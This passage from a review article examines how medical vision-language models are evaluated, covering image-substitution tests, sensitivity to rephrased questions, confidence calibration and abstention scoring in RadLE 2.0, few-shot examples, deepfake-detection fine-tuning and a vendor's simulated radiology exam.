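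With the images, the same change raised GPT-5's score to 90.9%. Gu and colleagues suggest that apparent competence may come from "shallow elimination heuristics", meaning that the model rules out options that don't fit instead of recognising the disease. This is probably part of the explanation, since a model shown a rash only has to recognise skin if the other four options are diseases of the brain, lungs and bowel. But it still has to look at the image to do that. Having the images raised GPT-5's score by 71 points on this version and by 29 points on the original. GPT-5 seems to have used the images in both cases, but was more successful at telling very different conditions apart than at choosing between similar ones.

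The "Unknown" option gave models without an image an easy way to avoid guessing. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini instead chose the original correct answer five to nine percentage points more often than before. Gu and colleagues conclude that the models treated "Unknown" as a weak distractor. GPT-5's results are consistent with this. If its wrong answers were spread evenly over the four distractors and it never chose "Unknown", removing one distractor would raise its score from 37.7% to about 45%, close to the 42.9% it reached. The paper describes the increase as consistent across all models, but o3's score fell by three points, perhaps because it sometimes chose "Unknown".

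### Swapping the image

For 40 NEJM questions, the team kept the text but replaced the picture with one that matched an incorrect option, making that option the correct answer. In one example, the original photograph showed dermatomyositis, a disease that inflames the skin and muscles. The replacements showed signs of endocarditis (an infection of the heart's lining), lichen planus (an itchy rash) or porphyria (a disorder that can blister the skin).

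| Model | Original image | Substituted image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.3% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.8% | 47.5% |
| o3 | 76.7% | 52.5% |
| o4-mini | 71.7% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 41.7% |

GPT-5's 32-point drop is large, but the model still gave the new correct answer about half the time. Random guessing would have scored 20%, and repeating the old answer would have scored zero, because that answer was now wrong. The new picture therefore clearly influenced GPT-5, which doesn't fit Gu and colleagues' description of a collapse in which models fail to revise their answers.

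The NEJM questions are public, so the models may have done so much better with the original images because they had learned to associate those particular pictures with their diagnoses. Another possible explanation, which Gu and colleagues acknowledge, is that the substituted images were harder. The team searched Google Images for pictures of the same type and part of the body, and checked by hand that each one matched its label. This is reasonable, but it doesn't guarantee that the new picture shows its disease as clearly as the journal's picture did.

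One published example looks like a case of this. The substituted picture was meant to show a brain aneurysm, but all five models diagnosed Paget disease, which deforms bone. Since they all gave the same wrong answer, the picture may be ambiguous or misleading. But GPT-4o's score didn't fall at all, which is hard to explain if the new pictures were much harder in general. Forty questions are too few to tell. Giving both versions to a group of doctors would help, because their scores should also fall if the new pictures are harder.

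The published examples also suggest that models fail in more than one way. GPT-5 kept the original answer, dermatomyositis, when the picture showed porphyria. When the picture was meant to show an aneurysm, GPT-5 dropped the original answer but chose the wrong replacement. The paper gives only overall accuracy, not separate counts of these two errors, so it is unclear how often the models failed to respond to the change.

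### Explanations that don't match the evidence

In the last of the six tests, asking for step-by-step reasoning on about 100 questions from NEJM and VQA-RAD lowered the accuracy of every model except o4-mini, which gained two to five points. A gain that small on so few questions could easily be due to chance. Raising o3's reasoning effort on another benchmark, OmniMedVQA, improved its results only slightly.

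The team also read the models' explanations by hand. Some correct answers came with descriptions of features that weren't in the image. In other cases, a model misread the image at the start and each later step made the mistake worse. Other explanations went through the image region by region but didn't lead to the right diagnosis. The paper doesn't report how often these failures occurred. For at least some of its examples, the team asked GPT-5 for its reasons only after it had answered, so those reasons are poor evidence of how it chose its answer.

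### A robustness score that rewards guessing

Gu and colleagues combine their first five tests into a single robustness score between 0 and 1. For each test i, they calculate a fragility f, and the final score is the average of 1 − f:

R = (1/5) × Σ (1 − fᵢ)

The paper uses this score to argue that newer models may be at least as brittle as older ones, despite their higher accuracy. The formula gives about 0.83 for GPT-5 and 0.95 for GPT-4o when applied to the published tables. But with the original images and options, GPT-5 answered 66% of the 175 image-dependent questions correctly, compared with 46% for GPT-4o.

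The formula produces this ranking because it mostly penalises changes in accuracy, and low accuracy can't fall as far. A program that picked options at random would score 20% in every version of every five-option test, with or without images, and so get a perfect robustness score of 1. The formula also treats image removal inconsistently. On the full NEJM and JAMA sets, it lowers a model's robustness score if accuracy falls without the images, but on the 175 selected questions it lowers the score if accuracy stays above chance without them. So a model that depended entirely on the images would do badly on the first part of the score and well on the second. The individual test results are therefore much more informative than the combined score.

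The paper's broader warning about benchmarks has better support. GPT-5 beat GPT-4o by 7 to 17 points on all five sets of medical questions in the study, but its chest X-ray reports were no better as measured by RadGraph F1, on which it scored 0.140 and GPT-4o scored 0.153.

### Rewritten exam questions

In *Performance Comparison of Cutting-Edge Large Language Models on the ACR In-Training Examination*, Young, Paloka and colleagues tested seven models, from GPT-4 to o3, on public questions from the exam that American radiology trainees take. To look for signs of contamination, they rewrote 63 questions and kept the original images, whereas Gu and colleagues had changed the images and kept the questions. A model that had memorised the old wording should do worse on the new version.

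Accuracy was 56.1% on the original questions and 49.2% on the rewritten ones. When Young and colleagues also required sound clinical reasoning, it was 44.4% and 40.0%. The difference between original and rewritten questions was not statistically significant in either case, and they conclude that contamination may have played a limited role.

That conclusion is possible, but the test was too small to support it firmly. Both scores moved in the direction expected from contamination, and a study with 63 questions can easily miss a real drop of seven points. The rewritten questions may also have been harder, since the team designed them to require new reasoning, and that would exaggerate the effect of contamination. Keeping the same image could hide part of the effect, because a model that had learned the diagnosis for a particular scan could still use it after the wording changed.

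### Rephrased questions and newer models

All the models in these two studies are old by the standards of late 2026, so their scores may no longer represent the models people use. Weak questions are still a problem with newer models, though. GPT-5.6-sol scored well above chance on the Polish exam questions that depended mainly on images, even when the images were withheld.

PSF-Med (2026), a leaderboard, measures how wording affects the answers of some newer models. Each model answers yes-or-no questions about X-rays from three collections, MIMIC, PadChest and VinDr, and then answers several rephrasings of each question. Each rephrasing is paired with the original question, and the pair counts as a flip if the answer switches between yes and no. Across all three collections, GPT-5.6 Sol flipped on 9.7% of pairs, Claude Opus 5 on 9.5% with reasoning and 8.4% without, and Kimi K3, an open-weight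 Chinese model, on 5.7%.

These rates come from the 500 hardest questions in each collection, so they don't estimate how often the models would flip on ordinary questions. In PadChest, the 500 are about 6% of the eligible questions. Kimi K3's rate may be too low. On MIMIC, nearly 10% of its responses were unreadable because its reasoning used up the space allowed for the answer. PSF-Med excluded these responses, which came from the questions on which the model reasoned longest. The version of 5 August 2026 listed GPT-5 mini's responses under GPT-5.6 Sol's name, an error the organisers corrected two days later.

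A model can have a low flip rate because it keeps giving the same wrong answer. The correct answer to every VinDr question was "yes", and GPT-5 mini had the lowest flip rate on these questions only because it nearly always answered "no".

| Model | Answered "yes" (correct) | Flipped when rephrased | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.8% | 17.7% | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 5, with reasoning | 32.8% | 13.5% | 0.69 |
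| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.1% | 16.2% | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 5, without reasoning | 15.0% | 10.6% | 0.58 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.3% | 8.0% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 mini | 4.2% | 5.1% | 0.36 |

The last column is an estimate that corrects for this tendency, in the same way that Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. If a model answers "yes" to a share y of the questions, two unrelated answers will differ with probability 2y(1 − y). The corrected agreement is

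1 − flip rate / (2y(1 − y))

If GPT-5 mini's answers to the original and rephrased questions were unrelated, they would differ only 8.0% of the time, so its flip rate of 5.1% isn't impressive. Claude Opus 5 with reasoning flipped on 13.5%, but unrelated answers would differ 44% of the time. Relative to these chance rates, GPT-5 mini goes from the most consistent model to the least. The chance rates are estimates that assume each model said "yes" about as often to the rephrased questions as to the originals.

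Flip rates are more useful when two models are about equally accurate. On PadChest, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 87.6% of the questions correctly and Claude Haiku 4.5 87.4%. But Haiku flipped on 11.8% of pairs and GPT-5.6 Sol on 3.8%, so a person using Haiku is more likely to get a different answer by rewording the question.

Some answers would flip even with the same wording. PSF-Med measured this for GPT-5 mini by sending it the same MIMIC questions and X-rays a second time. PSF-Med also ran the questions with a different X-ray and with no X-ray.

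| What changed | Share of GPT-5 mini's answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the same question and X-ray again) | 7.5% |
| The wording of the question | 11.2% |
| The X-ray | 41.6% |
| The X-ray was removed | 41.0% |

Answers changed less than four percentage points more often when the question was rephrased than when it was repeated word for word, so about two-thirds of the apparent sensitivity to wording may be ordinary variation between runs. PSF-Med includes no such word-for-word repeats for Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Kimi K3, and some of their changed answers are probably ordinary variation too.

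Changing the X-ray had a far larger effect than changing the words, as it should. The 41.6% isn't an error rate, because a new X-ray should change some answers but not others. The organisers established that 49 of the 500 swaps changed the correct answer and 97 preserved it, but they could not determine the effect of the other 354. Judged against the labels for the original X-rays, GPT-5 mini's accuracy fell from 68.3% to 57.0% when it received the wrong ones. Always answering "yes" would have scored about 59%, so the model's modest lead over that strategy came from the X-rays.

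## Confidence and knowing when not to answer

A doctor who has a model's answer about a single X-ray is unlikely to run a stress test, but can easily ask the model how sure it is. The reply is useful only if the model's confidence matches how often it is right, which researchers call calibration. The table shows invented results for 200 diagnoses.

| Stated confidence | Diagnoses | Correct | Share correct |
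|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 22 | 55% |
| 80% | 60 | 36 | 60% |
| 95% | 100 | 70 | 70% |

This model is overconfident, most of all when it claims to be nearly certain. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each row:

(40 × 0.05 + 60 × 0.20 + 100 × 0.25) / 200 = 0.195

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that the confidence is useful. The model was right in 64% of cases overall, so if it had stated 64% confidence every time, its ECE would have been zero. But a doctor couldn't have used that confidence to tell which answers to check. Researchers therefore also report an AUC, which here means the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer came with higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

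If a model admits doubt about a scan, the main drawback is usually that a radiologist has to spend time on it, but a confident error can stop anyone from looking further. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, warn that such an error could lead a doctor to skip laboratory tests or delay treatment. In a chest imaging study by Song and colleagues in Seoul, better-written rationales helped readers accept correct advice but could also make them rely too much on wrong advice (reported in AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*). Expertise, which a patient at home doesn't have, seemed to offer some protection.

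### RadLE 2.0

The first version of RadLE forbade models from expressing uncertainty. In July 2026 the same laboratory, at Ashoka University in India, released RadLE 2.0, which rewards it. The team compared 16 models with a panel of radiologists on 200 cases. Each model rates its confidence in its diagnosis from 0 to 4, or answers "I don't know". According to The Decoder, a correct high-confidence answer earns full points, a wrong one loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. The laboratory publishes three indices, and each has a different leader.

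| Index | What it measures | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| RadLE-C (the main one) | Accuracy weighted by confidence | Claude Fable 5 |
| RadLE-A | Accuracy on all 200 cases | Gemini 3 Pro |
| RadLE-H | Reliability of the answers given, share of cases handled alone, and success in passing uncertain cases to a specialist | Muse Spark 1.1 |

The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 on the main index, and Claude Fable 5 scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy was close to the radiologists'. Meta had recently cut the hallucination rate of its Muse Spark model nearly in half, because the model more often declined to answer instead of answering wrongly.

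The main index can't be converted into an accuracy. A radiologist could score about 989 by answering every case with full confidence and getting 75% right, or by getting 99 cases right and answering "I don't know" to the other 101. The size of the radiologists' 231-point lead over Claude Fable 5 is also uncertain. If the model had answered every case with full confidence, the 95% interval around its score would extend about 256 points either side. The interval would be narrower if the model often declined or hedged, and a case-by-case comparison could detect smaller differences.

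Many open-weight and medical models attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, frequently with medium or high confidence. Several leading commercial models also made many highly confident errors. The laboratory says several models would have scored much better if they had declined to answer more often. Some models were clearly better than others at handing over uncertain cases, so *The Decoder*'s conclusion that models "still lack any sense of their own limits" is too strong.

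Radiologists are not perfectly calibrated either. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (2024) compared phrases such as "may" and "likely" in 2,662 chest X-ray reports from a Boston hospital with CT reports on the same patients. The radiologists were underconfident when they expressed low confidence and overconfident when they expressed high confidence. *80% Confidence, Only 37% Success* (Gueta, 2026), an article on the Israeli news site ynet, describes a study in which professionals got only about 37% of difficult X-rays right but remained highly confident.

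### How the scoring rule works

Suppose a model has a chance p of being right and stakes c points on its answer. It gains c if it is right and loses c if it is wrong, so its expected score is

p × c − (1 − p) × c = c(2p − 1)

If a right answer gains ten points and a wrong one loses ten, an answer with a 70% chance of being right gains 4 points on average, and one with a 40% chance loses 2. Answering therefore gains points on average only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

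If this rule applied at every level of confidence, the best strategy would be to claim full confidence in any answer more likely to be right than wrong, and the middle of the scale would be useless. For example, an answer with a 60% chance of being right would score 1 point on average at a stake of five and 2 points at a stake of ten. RadLE 2.0 may avoid this problem, depending on how many points it assigns to each level. Its maximum of 2,000 works out at ten points per case, so the points are not simply the rating from 0 to 4.

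Other scoring rules do reward a model for stating its actual confidence. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 100% gives an average penalty of 0.40, while stating 60% gives 0.24, the lowest possible.

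The size of the penalty can also change which model ranks first. In the next table, three invented models each answer 200 cases, with ten points at stake in each case.

| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | No penalty | Half penalty | Equal penalty | Double penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 80 | 0 | 1,200 | 800 | 400 | −400 |
| B | 90 | 20 | 90 | 900 | 800 | 700 | 500 |
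| C | 90 | 110 | 0 | 900 | 350 | −200 | −1,300 |

B and C are equally accurate, with 90 correct diagnoses each, but B scores 900 points higher under the equal penalty because it declined to answer most of the cases that C got wrong. A beats B when errors carry no penalty, ties with it at half penalty and loses at any higher penalty. Without a penalty, guessing can only raise a model's score, so a benchmark that reports only accuracy rewards guessing.

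In general, if a wrong answer loses k times as many points as a right one earns, answering raises the expected score when p, the probability of being right, exceeds k / (1 + k). Spain's entrance examination for medical residents deducts a third of a point for each error, so its threshold is 25%. A penalty of nine points would raise the threshold to 90%. RadLE's equal penalty is a reasonable default, but no single penalty suits both a radiologist who will check every scan and a patient who will act on the answer alone. Scoring "I don't know" as zero also ignores the time a specialist must then spend on the case. That is one reason to read RadLE-C alongside RadLE-H, which gives credit for cases the model handles without help.

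A model also needs a usable estimate of p to apply any such threshold. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026), which tests open language models on the Spanish examination, points out that the most likely of four options always has a probability of at least 25%. A model that used its own probabilities as p would therefore never leave a question blank. The study instead estimates p from how often the model was right at similar confidence on its other seven examinations.

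### What a stated confidence is worth

*Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues) compared two ways of estimating how sure a model is. The researchers gave four models 94 multiple-choice cases from a Korean teaching site and ran each case 20 times. One estimate was the confidence percentage the model stated with its first answer, and the other was the share of the 20 runs that produced its most common answer. The researchers also multiplied that share by the average stated confidence, so an answer given in 12 of 20 runs with an average confidence of 80% scores 0.6 × 80 = 48.

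| Model | First answer correct | AUC, stated confidence | AUC, agreement between runs | AUC, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.5% | 0.532 | 0.790 | 0.826 |
| GPT-5 | 67.0% | 0.719 | 0.740 | 0.767 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 48.9% | 0.706 | 0.668 | 0.676 |
| GPT-4o | 43.6% | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.629 |

Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, but its stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones. This weakness may explain why it led RadLE 2.0 on accuracy but not on the confidence-weighted index, though that benchmark used different cases and prompts.

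Han and colleagues conclude that the combined score is more reliable than either estimate alone. The improvement over stated confidence is convincing for Gemini 3 Pro. For the other three models, the differences are small compared with the uncertainty that comes with 94 cases, and Claude's first stated confidence did slightly better than its combined score. Asking 20 times also costs 20 times as much.

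Agreement between runs can mislead too, because a model can repeat the same mistake. Byun and colleagues tested eight open models on questions about medical images and measured confidence by agreement over 20 runs. All eight were overconfident. The largest Qwen3-VL model they tested had an average confidence of 95% but was right 65% of the time. The smallest was about as overconfident, with an average confidence of 86% and an accuracy of 56%. Step-by-step reasoning and different ways of asking for confidence didn't reliably help.

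Rescaling the confidence scores afterwards worked much better. In Platt scaling, researchers use questions with known answers to fit a curve that converts a model's confidence into its actual chance of being right. Among models with seven or eight billion parameters, this cut the average ECE of stated confidence from 0.243 to 0.038 on closed questions and from 0.419 to 0.042 on open ones. But the curve doesn't change how answers rank by confidence, so an error given with high confidence still ranks above a correct answer given with low confidence, and the AUC stays the same. Byun and colleagues raised the AUC by an average of 5.3 points by adding a signal of whether the answer was grounded in the image.

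A curve fitted on one hospital's cases may also fail on another's. *Answer or Defer?* (2026), a study of brain MRI, notes that existing methods for handing cases to a person rely on data similar to the cases the model will be used on. It also cites audits in which models answered nearly everything and gave their wrong answers an average confidence of 0.82 to 0.97.

### Training a model to state its confidence

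Developers can also train the model to state its confidence more accurately. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2026) does this with the 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma. The model writes a chest X-ray report and rates its confidence from 0 to 10, either once for the whole report or after each sentence. For a sentence with stated confidence q (the rating divided by 10), the training reward is proportional to log(q) if the radiologist's report supports the sentence and log(1 − q) if it doesn't. Wrong sentences are therefore penalised more when the model is more confident, since log(1 − q) is −2.30 at a confidence of 0.9 but only −0.92 at 0.6. The average reward is highest when q equals the true chance that the sentence is right.

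The next table groups the sentences by stated confidence, with shares calculated from the published totals.

| Stated confidence | Sentences before training | Supported | Sentences after training | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 50 | about 30% | 1,683 | 28% |
| 6–7 | 953 | 31% | 2,528 | 40% |
| 8–9 | 3,749 | 45% | 2,053 | 56% |
| 10 | 1,379 | 45% | 53 | 64% |

Before training, sentences the model rated 10 were no more reliable than those it rated 8 or 9. After training, accuracy rose with each step up the scale, and the model gave fewer than 1% of sentences a 10. It was still overconfident, as more than a third of the sentences rated 10 lacked support. The sentence-level ECE fell from 0.438 to 0.239. The AUC rose from 0.558 to 0.633, so the ratings became modestly more useful for deciding which sentences to check. Bani-Harouni and colleagues recommend flagging low-rated sentences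 for review, because deleting them would also remove many correct findings.

Ratings of whole reports improved more, with ECE falling from 0.642 to 0.106. These figures depend on the automated metric GREEN. When three raters judged 50 reports, the model's confidence correlated only weakly with their average ratings (0.27, up from 0.07 before training). With so few reports, that correlation is barely distinguishable from zero, so the abstract's claim that the scores are "well aligned with clinicians' judgment" is too strong.

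In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) trained a model's confidence on multiple-choice questions about medical images. They also gave it versions of the questions with a black image or different wrong options. They measured how often the model answered each version correctly over ten tries, then trained it to lower its confidence by as much as its accuracy fell. For MedGemma, the average expected calibration error (ECE) over three benchmarks dropped from 0.416 to 0.155.

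On MedXpertQA, the hardest of the three, MedGemma's ECE dropped from 0.656 to 0.184, but its AUC was 0.514, close to chance. Its confidence better reflected how often it was wrong on such questions, but barely distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. It answered about 23% of them correctly, so under RadLE's equal penalty the sensible policy would be to hand over every case.

In *Separating Capability from Confidence*, Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026) warn that training answers and confidence together may also interfere with learning the answers and push confidence towards either extreme, so they train the two separately. They test whether confidence drops when a different image makes a previously correct answer wrong. If it doesn't, the model is probably basing its confidence on something other than the image.

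### Skin, deepfakes and emotion

There is less evidence on skin conditions, but it supports the same conclusion. Dolphin and Knowles asked three general-purpose models to rate their confidence out of five. Dermatologists tended to agree more with diagnoses that the models rated higher, but all three models were overconfident. Their ratings for the first-choice diagnosis also hardly varied, with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.5 points. A clinic that sent a doctor only the cases where the model had low confidence would therefore fail to refer many cases that the dermatologists found uncertain.

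Wang and colleagues tested abstention more directly by covering the main lesion in 200 skin images. MedGemma still gave a diagnosis for 88% of them, usually basal cell carcinoma. When the prompt asked for a description first, the model declined to give one in 72% of cases. This simple change brought a large improvement, but its value also depends on how often the new prompt made the model decline when the lesion was visible.

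GPT-4o's probabilities of "fake" were too high in two of Ren and colleagues' deepfake collections and too low in the third, so a single rescaling curve couldn't correct them. Such a curve might have helped GPT-5.5 on the crisis videos, where the model's ratings were more informative than its yes-or-no verdicts.

In Hallmen and colleagues' work on emotion, a similar rescaling step accounted for most of the gain over written answers. But calibration needs a different definition for emotion, because there is often no agreed answer. One option is to compare a model's confidence that a face looks angry with the share of observers who would call it angry. Under this definition, if 60% of observers would call a face angry, a well-calibrated model would be 60% confident that it looks angry.

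## What examples, fine-tuning and specialist training add

A model that fails a zero-shot test may be unable to pick out what matters in the image, or it may never have learned what kind of answer the test requires. A doctor new to a hospital's report form has the second problem, which a few completed forms would solve. Researchers can try to tell the two apart by giving the model examples or further training and measuring how much its score rises.

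### Solved cases in the prompt

The easiest way to help a model is to give it a handful of worked examples. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SMMILE* benchmark tests how well models learn from them. Its 111 expert-written problems cover six specialties and 13 types of image. Together they contain 517 sets of image, question and answer, or about three or four solved cases before each new question.

The lab publishes average scores for 16 models, led by Qwen2.5-VL-72B at 39% and GPT-4o at 34%. The medical model LLaVA-Med came last at 5%, behind a text-only Llama model at 15%. These averages don't separate runs with examples from runs without, so they can't show how much the examples helped. The marking is also unreliable. In three of the published samples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got credit for an error message stating that an image was too large.

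The sample answers suggest that examples can hurt when models copy from them. When asked whether a patient with a normal chest X-ray could safely go home, four models said no and diagnosed a perforated gut in identical words, probably copied from a solved case in the prompt.

In *NeuroVLM-Bench*, Trojachanec Dineva, Andonov and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of examples. They gathered 29,538 brain images from public MRI and CT datasets and asked models to sort them into tumour, stroke, multiple sclerosis, other abnormality or normal. They narrowed 20 models down to nine, which they tested on a held-out quarter of the images. They tested each model without examples (zero-shot) and then with 20 solved examples, four per category.

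The table shows each result zero-shot and then with examples. Average F1 weights all five categories equally, even rare ones. The paper's "accuracy" appears to be balanced accuracy across the five categories, and its "micro-F1" is close to the share of all images a model got right.

| Model | Average F1 | Balanced accuracy | Images right | Calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.577 → 0.594 | 60.5% → 69.8% | 74.1% → 74.7% | 0.226 → 0.212 |
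| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.564 → 0.612 | 61.6% → 68.4% | 72.0% → 75.8% | 0.231 → 0.178 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.561 → 0.580 | 58.2% → 72.5% | 74.0% → 71.2% | 0.186 → 0.217 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.537 → 0.578 | 61.8% → 67.9% | 70.6% → 72.2% | 0.142 → 0.173 |
| GPT-4o | 0.517 → 0.595 | 51.2% → 70.1% | 70.9% → 72.9% | 0.225 → 0.205 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.454 → 0.520 | 49.0% → 57.3% | 65.7% → 70.0% | 0.253 → 0.229 |
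| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 0.419 → 0.557 | 45.9% → 59.1% | 63.6% → 72.5% | 0.318 → 0.261 |
| MedGemma 1 4B | 0.380 → 0.409 | 38.8% → 44.5% | 58.5% → 60.8% | 0.345 → 0.358 |
| Qwen 2.5-VL 32B | 0.358 → 0.205 | 36.4% → 25.0% | 57.5% → 48.1% | 0.344 → 0.393 |

MedGemma 1.5 4B, a small medical model, gained the most in average F1 from examples. With them, it passed the zero-shot scores of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash and came close to those of GPT-5 Chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Trojachanec Dineva and colleagues give Gemini 2.5 Flash's zero-shot score as 0.612 in their text, but that is its score with examples. In the fairer comparison, where every model got the same examples, all five proprietary models still had a higher average F1. But MedGemma's gap to the best of them shrank from 0.158 to 0.055, which suggests that much of its zero-shot weakness came from unfamiliarity with the task.

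Examples didn't help every model or improve every measure. With examples, GPT-5 Chat detected more of the rarer conditions but got fewer images right overall, and its confidence matched its accuracy less closely. This match, called calibration, improved for five models and worsened for four. Qwen got worse on every measure in the table.

Naming the subtype of a disease remained very hard. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 rose only from 0.323 to 0.330, MedGemma 1.5's rose from 0.071 to 0.137, and GPT-4o's fell. This isn't surprising, because four examples can't illustrate all of the dataset's 11 tumour types.

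The make-up of the dataset also makes the gains hard to interpret. Every CT image showed either a stroke or a normal brain, and every FLAIR image (a type of MRI) showed either multiple sclerosis or a normal brain. A model could learn these pairings from the examples and rule out most of the wrong answers without recognising any disease. That would not work in a hospital, where CT scans also show tumours. The published intervals are probably too narrow as well, because many images are slices from the same patient. All the multiple sclerosis images, for example, came from 72 people.

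### Fine-tuning Gemini to spot deepfakes

Fine-tuning can use thousands of examples instead of 20. In *Exploring Gemini 2.5 for Explainable Deepfake Detection under Black-Box Constraints*, Kim, Choi and Woo (2025) paid to fine-tune Gemini 2.5 through Google's cloud service, which let them adjust a few settings but not see inside the model. They trained it on two collections of faces. The first, FaceForensics++, contains real videos and four kinds of manipulated ones, and they trained Gemini to answer yes or no when asked whether a face was fake. The second, DD-VQA, adds written descriptions of visible flaws, such as blurry hairlines or mismatched eyebrows, so they also trained Gemini to describe such flaws.

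On FaceForensics++, the accuracy of the smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rose from 45.0% to 85.0%. Kim and colleagues still call the gains on this collection modest. The new accuracy looks modest next to the trained detectors, which scored 96% to 99%, or next to a program that always answers "fake", which would score 80% because the collection has four fakes for every real video. The next table averages the published rates for the four kinds of fake.

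| Version of Gemini 2.5 Flash | Fakes caught | Real faces cleared | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 31.9% | 97.1% | 45.0% | 64.5% |
| Fine-tuned | 92.2% | 56.0% | 85.0% | 74.1% |
| Fine-tuned with equal numbers of real and fake | 82.0% | 88.9% | 83.4% | 85.5% |
| Always answering "fake" | 100% | 0% | 80.0% | 50.0% |

Most of the first jump in accuracy came from Gemini calling far more faces fake after fine-tuning on mostly fake examples. Zero-shot, it had called most faces real. Kim and colleagues then duplicated the real examples until there were as many real as fake. Accuracy fell slightly, but balanced accuracy rose by another 11 points, so the model had become better at telling real from fake.

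On DD-VQA, fine-tuning raised Flash's accuracy from 57.6% to 88.2%, just ahead of the best previous system at 87.5%. Kim and colleagues present this as the more impressive result, but a lead of less than one point is weak evidence that Gemini is better when it comes from the best of four fine-tuned versions. The other three scored between 79% and 81%.

They suggest that the benefit depends on the dataset because yes-or-no labels teach a vision-language model little, while descriptions direct it to the relevant flaws. This is plausible, but the figures can be explained without it. DD-VQA's published precision and recall imply a balanced accuracy of roughly 65% before fine-tuning and 87% after, almost the same as on FaceForensics++ with balanced training. Much of the apparent contrast therefore comes from the mix of real and fake faces and from weaker competing models on DD-VQA. The two datasets'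 images also differ in compression. Fine-tuning on the same images with and without the descriptions would be a cleaner test.

The descriptions changed how Gemini wrote. Its BLEU score, which measures shared wording, rose from 0.009 to 0.555, compared with 0.408 for the previous best system. Much of that gain could come from learning the annotators' stock phrases, such as "the person's eyes look very fake because", so it is weak evidence that Gemini got better at finding flaws.

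Even so, the study suggests that lack of training on the task is the more likely explanation for Gemini's poor zero-shot results. Before fine-tuning, Flash caught only 4% of the fakes made with NeuralTextures, one of the four methods. After balanced fine-tuning it caught 64%, so the images must have contained evidence that the model could learn to use. However, the training and test faces came from the same collections, so it is still unknown whether a fine-tuned Gemini could detect fakes from new generators, on which trained detectors often fail. The experiments cost about $5,000 for FaceForensics++ and $300 for DD-VQA.

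### A radiology model on simulated exams

Specialist training goes much further. Harrison.ai trained Harrison.Rad 1.5 on about 6.5 million imaging studies, mostly X-rays, and 18 million conversations about them. Mall and colleagues tested it on the company's own imitation of a British radiology exam, because the real exam papers are not public.

The tests imitated two exam formats. In the older one, which the Royal College of Radiologists retired in 2025, each sheet had 30 X-rays, about half of them normal, and a candidate had to get 27 right to pass. The newer one has 25 abnormal X-rays per sheet, each worth up to five marks. Harrison.Rad 1.5+ is a version of Harrison.Rad 1.5 that can also consult Harrison.ai's other models.

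| Model | Older format, sheets passed (of 70) | Newer format, sheets passed (of 16) | Newer format, median mark (of 125) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison.Rad 1.5+ | 15.7% | 62.5% | 86.5 |
| Harrison.Rad 1.5 | 24.3% | 50.0% | 73.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0% | 44.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0% | 0% | 38.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | 23.0 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0% | 0% | 18.0 |

Pass rates exaggerate the gap in the older format. On separate multiple-choice questions about whether an X-ray was normal, Harrison.Rad 1.5 scored 82.8% and GPT-5.4 scored 70.6%. If those were the chances of getting each X-ray right, independently of the others, a model would pass about 22% of sheets at the higher rate and 1% at the lower. Harrison.Rad 1.5's pass rate of 24.3% is below the 40% to 59% of human candidates who passed the real exam at the first attempt, though the imitation exam may not be equally hard.

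The set-up also favoured the company's model, Harrison.Rad. Mall and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off and limited Claude Opus 4.7 to 100 tokens, which is very short for a description of an X-ray, while allowing Harrison.Rad 300. A language model graded the newer format against estimated pass marks that averaged 73 out of 125. The company's own radiologists would have set a pass mark that Mall and colleagues describe as "significantly lower (~50%)", which could mean half of all marks (62.5) or half of the estimate (about 37). GPT-5.4's median score would fail at 62.5 but pass at 37.

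The exam X-rays were not in Harrison.Rad's training data, but the model had trained on similar images and a similar task of describing findings. Its lead was smaller on 13,390 multiple-choice questions about the diagnosis, where Harrison.Rad 1.5 scored 82.0%, MedGemma 27B 79.3% and GPT-5.4 77.6%. GPT-5.4 was slightly better at telling left from right.

The evidence still favours Harrison.Rad on X-rays. Its lead in the newer exam format is large, and radiologists in an outside study preferred its predecessor's reports to Gemini 2.5's. But we can't tell from the exam how much better it would do than a leading general-purpose model with reasoning switched on.

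### RADAR and abdominal CT

In September 2026, *Science* published a paper on RADAR, a model from Alibaba's DAMO Academy and a hospital in Hangzhou. RADAR covers only contrast-enhanced CT scans of the abdomen, but its developers call it a generalist. It checks 18 organs and other structures for 146 findings, whereas older programs looked for a single disease. According to the developers' summary, it learned from more than 400,000 scans and radiologists' reports on them, so nobody had to mark abnormalities by hand.

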